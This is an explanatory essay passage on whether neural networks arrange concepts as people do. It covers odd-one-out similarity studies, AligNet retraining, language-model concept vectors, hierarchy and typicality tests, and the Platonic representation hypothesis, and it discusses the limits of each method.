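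Tripling one number removes the match with people, although no information is lost and a later layer could divide by three. A network with a low correlation can therefore still represent the same properties as people but weight them differently. Three pairs are also far too few for a test, because a random network would put them in the same order as people one time in six.

### The odd one out among 1,854 objects

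Martin Hebart and colleagues ran the task on a large scale, according to *From fluffy to valuable* (2020), an account by their Max Planck institute, MPI CBS. Nearly 5,500 people judged almost 1.5 million combinations of everyday objects. Given a koala, a doormat and a pretzel, some people might pick the koala as the odd one out because it is the only living thing, while others might pick the pretzel because it is the only one that isn't fluffy. Whether two objects seem to belong together also depends on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato, which goes with milk if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks.

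To explain the choices, the researchers gave each object a short list of numbers, none negative and most close to zero, and adjusted the lists until they could predict which object people would pick. Forty-nine numbers, or dimensions, per object were enough. People could usually name what each dimension measured, such as "animal-related", "fluffy" or "valuable". The number of dimensions depends on the data and the fitting method. A later set of 4.7 million choices gave 66, and another way of fitting the same choices gave 68.

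Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, put the same 4.7 million questions to two models that are now several generations old. ChatGPT-3.5 read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw the pictures. The researchers extracted 66 dimensions from each model's choices, of which 31 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport. Only people had dimensions for "red", "white" and "black", while the models made some finer distinctions between kinds of object, such as between livestock and wild animals.

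ChatGPT had little information about colour because the descriptions it received defined the kind of object and left out most of what the particular picture showed. More detailed descriptions made its choices more human-like. Missing information does not explain Gemini's results, because Gemini received the pictures and still had no dimensions for red or black.

These results describe the models' answers, and the internal vectors can give different results. For Qwen2-VL, a model that handles both pictures and text, Du and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between the human table and a table built from the model's answers, and 0.42 between the human table and one built from its vectors. The vectors came from the part of the model that processes pictures, so later layers may account for the difference.

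### Visual properties and meaning

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied VGG-16, an older image classifier. A classifier cannot be asked which of three images is the odd one out, so they inferred its choices from its activation vectors. For each of 20 million triplets, they took the two images whose vectors were most similar as the pair and the third as the odd one out. The resulting table correlated at 0.55 with the human one.

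Two raters then labelled the dimensions without knowing which came from people. The human dimensions mostly concerned meaning, such as being food, while many of the network's were visual, such as being round or green, or mixed meaning with appearance. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from captions.

VGG-16 had a dimension that looked like "animal", but Mahner and colleagues found that it differed from the human animal dimension. Some animals scored high for people and very low for the network, and some cages, mesh and natural objects scored high for the network. The usual checks had still supported the "animal" label. For example, pictures designed to strongly activate a dimension tended to fit its label.

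The network and people also often used different dimensions to choose the same odd one out, so their matching answers overstate how similar their reasons were.

People had time to think about what the objects were, whereas VGG-16 did not answer any questions. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people may also rely on visual properties when they recognise an object at a glance. Still, the two models differed from people in opposite directions. ChatGPT used meaning where people also used colour and shape, while VGG-16 used visual properties where people used meaning.

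### A lizard among the plants

Classifiers may get broad categories wrong because training rewards them for distinguishing every label from every other, and the labels don't indicate that a dog has more in common with a trout than with a teapot. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* cites work by Papyan and colleagues showing that the classes in a classifier's last layer tend towards the corners of a simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart. If the classes fully reached those corners, the last layer would contain no hierarchy.

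*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* isolates the effect of the labels by comparing two sets of networks with the same design, training images and random starting points. One set learned category labels and the other learned to reproduce a language model's vectors. The second set matched people's similarity judgements better.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, measured the problem and tried to correct it. They collected a new set of odd-one-out judgements, called Levels, from about 500 people, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025). Some triplets came from broadly different categories, some from within one category, and some had two images from one class and a third from another. They then gave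 several vision models further training, using a method called AligNet:

1. They took one large vision model as a teacher and replaced each of its vectors x with Wx + b, a list of weighted sums of the original numbers. They chose W and b so that the teacher's odd-one-out choices matched people's, including how divided people were. A penalty on W protected the fine distinctions the model already made.
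2. They used the teacher to sort ImageNet into 500 clusters and drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another.
3. They recorded the probability the teacher gave to each possible choice.
4. They trained the other models to reproduce those probabilities.

The table shows how often the models picked the same odd one out as most people did. Guessing would give 33%.

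| Kind of triplet | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two of one class, one of another | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The lowest score in the first row is for ViT-B, an image classifier. It was good at telling classes apart but barely better than chance at judging which broad categories belong together. Its vectors for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits that shared their colour, texture or background. After the training, the lizard vectors moved closer to those for other animals. The retrained models could score higher than the rate at which people agreed with one another because they were scored against the majority's answer, which individual people often do not give.

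Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the models on ordinary classification as well as on human judgements. The second test alone would prove little, because the models had been trained to copy those judgements. With only one labeled example per class, classification accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, it rose by up to 9.5 points. The new arrangement therefore made a practical difference. A model that learns "animal" from a single picture of a lizard will do better if it represents lizards as more similar to dogs than to ferns.

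The teacher's transformation uses only weighted sums, which cannot add information. The information needed to group animals as people do was therefore already in the teacher's vectors, but it had little effect on the distances between them.

Adding language does not remove the gap. On Levels, two Gemini models that handle text and images, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models did before retraining, or slightly better, but much worse than the retrained ones.

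### Concepts from definitions

Single words are awkward for studying a language model's concepts, since a word like "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead prompted models with some definitions, each followed by its word, and then a new definition such as "Earth's natural satellite". They took the model's activation vector when it was about to produce the word.

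LLaMA3-70B, the study's main model, gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24. The correlation between its table of similarities and the table after 120 examples also rose, from 0.80 after one example to 0.97 after 24. The examples were chosen at random, so the high correlation means that the model's concepts kept nearly the same relations to one another whichever examples came first.

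These vectors also matched human judgements fairly well. Assigning each object to the category with the nearest average vector was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 77.9% for FastText, a simpler method that gives every word one fixed vector. The vectors also predicted human ratings of properties, such as how fast different animals are, with a correlation above 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and property. On the odd-one-out task, they predicted 52.4% of people's choices, compared with 43.5% for FastText. The highest score any method could be expected to reach is about 67.7%, because people disagree with one another.

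The largest gaps involved colour, texture and shape. In a separate study, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people and models on about 4,442 words and reported a similar pattern. Text may contain too little about how things look and feel.

A model's arrangement of concepts may be stable within one task but change across tasks. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated the structure of 30 concepts in more than one way, including asking which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) reports that, in that study, people's structure stayed consistent even across cultures, whereas the models' structure varied with the task. Those models date from 2023 or earlier.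 The definitions experiment varied only the examples in the prompt, so it doesn't test whether a model's structure stays consistent across tasks.

### Animal, mammal, dog

Similarity tables show which concepts are close, but not which concepts include others. Kiho Park and colleagues proposed in 2024 that language models represent a hierarchy by making each step to a narrower concept perpendicular to the broader one. In a made-up example, let "animal" be (2, 0, 0), "mammal" (2, 1, 0) and "dog" (2, 1, 1). The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to "animal" because the products of their entries add up to zero. The step from "mammal" to "dog" is (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to "mammal". Each step adds detail without changing the value along the broader category's direction. Swapping "mammal" for "bird" would change the second number but not the first.

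However, random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. In 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, where 0 is a right angle. If all animal words share some pattern and mammals differ from other animals in some unrelated way, the step to "mammal" will be almost perpendicular to the shared pattern, whether or not the model uses the hierarchy. A good control would be a made-up hierarchy of randomly grouped words. Nava and Wyart's result is also relevant here, since they found a hierarchical layout even in word2vec's simple vectors.

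### Robins and penguins

People also consider some members of a category more typical than others. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 language models against three studies from the 1970s, in which people rated how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories.

They first grouped each model's word vectors into clusters and compared these with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the vectors that enter the first layer and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Word2vec and the similar method GloVe came close to the large models, so this degree of agreement takes little more than counting which words appear near each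 other.

Typicality was much harder for the models to match. For most models, the correlation between human typicality ratings and the model's own scores was below 0.2. That figure comes from the vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has processed the word in any context, so it is a poor guide to what the whole model represents, especially since vectors taken after a definition predicted graded human ratings well.

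Shani and colleagues conclude more broadly that models compress their categories efficiently, while people keep "inefficient" ones that preserve nuance. They score a set of categories by adding the information needed to specify the set to the spread of the items within each category, and a lower score counts as more efficient. They grouped the model's vectors with a clustering method that works by making that spread small. This gives the model's clusters an advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes, so part of the difference in efficiency may come from the method.

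### Do all good networks end up alike?

If networks with different designs and training keep arriving at similar arrangements, the reason may be that they learn about the same world. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models approach one shared representation of reality as they grow. John Wentworth's related natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the structure of the world makes certain summaries, such as "tree", useful to a wide range of minds and machines. If both were true, a capable network would tend to acquire many of our concepts without anyone teaching it to.

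Some evidence suggests that networks arrange concepts as humans do. In the experiment with definitions, the better of 67 language models had similar tables, while the weak ones each differed from the rest in their own way. Models whose tables were closer to LLaMA3-70B's tended to do better on tests of language and reasoning (rank correlation 0.83). *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) collects similar matches from children's concept learning, brain recordings and the perception of smells.

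Networks could also converge because they learn from the same material. Most language models train on much the same text, which people wrote using human concepts, so the models' agreement might reflect those concepts more than the world. Vision models do not always agree. In the AligNet study, models trained on different objectives arranged concepts differently, especially the classifiers, and their arrangements became similar only after the models were retrained on human judgements.

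Networks can also become more alike without becoming more like people. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) used more than 600 vision models to predict brain activity in people and monkeys. Larger models with more training data predicted it better, and differences between designs shrank, but the improvement levelled off in every kind of recording. Further training on brain data brought additional gains, so these networks could do better than they did through scale alone.

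### How much does a high score prove?

One broad distinction can produce a high correlation. Imagine two systems that both separate animals from everything else and have nothing more in common. Give each pair of items a similarity of 1 if they are on the same side of that division and 0 if not, then add random variation with a variance of 0.1, independently in each system. With equal numbers of animals and other things, the shared division has a variance of about 0.25, so the correlation between the tables is

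0.25 / (0.25 + 0.1) ≈ 0.71

This correlation is higher than VGG-16's 0.55 with people, even though the two systems' similarities among animals are unrelated. Calculating the correlation separately for pairs of animals would reveal the mismatch, because the result would be close to zero. Levels uses three kinds of triplet for the same purpose.

Matching tables may also not lead to matching behaviour. *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* compared more than 200 networks with monkeys, children and adults on matching tasks. As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' choices moved further from those of human adults, as the monkeys' did. Yet similarity analysis found structure that the networks shared with every human group. A network can evidently arrange objects much as people do without using that arrangement when a task calls for it. The researchers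 who ran the definitions experiment similarly concede that language models may not use those orderly vectors when they write ordinary text.

### Same picture, different insides

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that a network can behave perfectly and still be disorganised inside. They studied tiny networks that each draw one picture. The network receives a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Because the number of positions is limited, the researchers could display every unit's response as a picture and see exactly how the network produces the final image.

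Two networks can produce the same image with differently organized units inside. In Picbreeder, an online project, people chose images they liked and a program bred variations of the networks that drew them. One of the resulting networks drew a skull, and researchers trained another network to draw the same skull using gradients, the usual method. The bred network had built the image from orderly parts, and changing its weights varied the underlying features in sensible ways. The units of the gradient-trained network showed jumbled patterns.

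Kumar and colleagues call the jumble a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if separate parts of the network do what one mechanism could, as when a network learns addition separately for physics and calculus problems. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect one another, as when changing a person's hair colour in an image also changes the leaves behind them. Othello-GPT appears to follow the rule for flipping discs in a fractured way, using separate units that each handle one pattern in one part of the board.

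A fractured concept of "animal" might consist of one mechanism for pets on carpets, another for fish in water and so on. On familiar pictures, the network's answers and perhaps its similarity table would look right. The problem would appear when the network saw a fish on a carpet, or when someone changed one mechanism and the others stayed the same. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent on everything observed and still respond differently to an intervention.

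The skull example shows that this can happen, but it doesn't establish that it happens in large models. A network that draws one picture doesn't have to generalise, whereas a language model is trained on the same concept in many settings, which might favour a single mechanism. The two networks also had very different histories, since the bred one developed gradually through a series of other images. Kumar and colleagues present the extension to large models as a hypothesis and do not claim that gradient training must have this result.

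The best counterevidence so far comes from sentences, where McCoy and colleagues' formula for combining words with their roles worked even for new combinations. The models they studied therefore do not seem to handle each combination separately. The formula also held in three classes of small networks that manipulated lists, and in a large language model, GPT-OSS, on arithmetic, logic and computer code. Their edits to the vectors also had the intended effects, which answers the worry about interventions for these cases.

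It is less clear how deep the order goes. Griffiths and colleagues point out that language and code come from systems with symbolic rules, so it makes sense that a network trained on them would approximate such rules. They think the network probably falls somewhere between simply implementing a symbolic system and working in a wholly different way. A word's role in a sentence is also a different kind of relation from the one between a dog and a trout, so a model could track who chased whom perfectly and still group lizards with plants.
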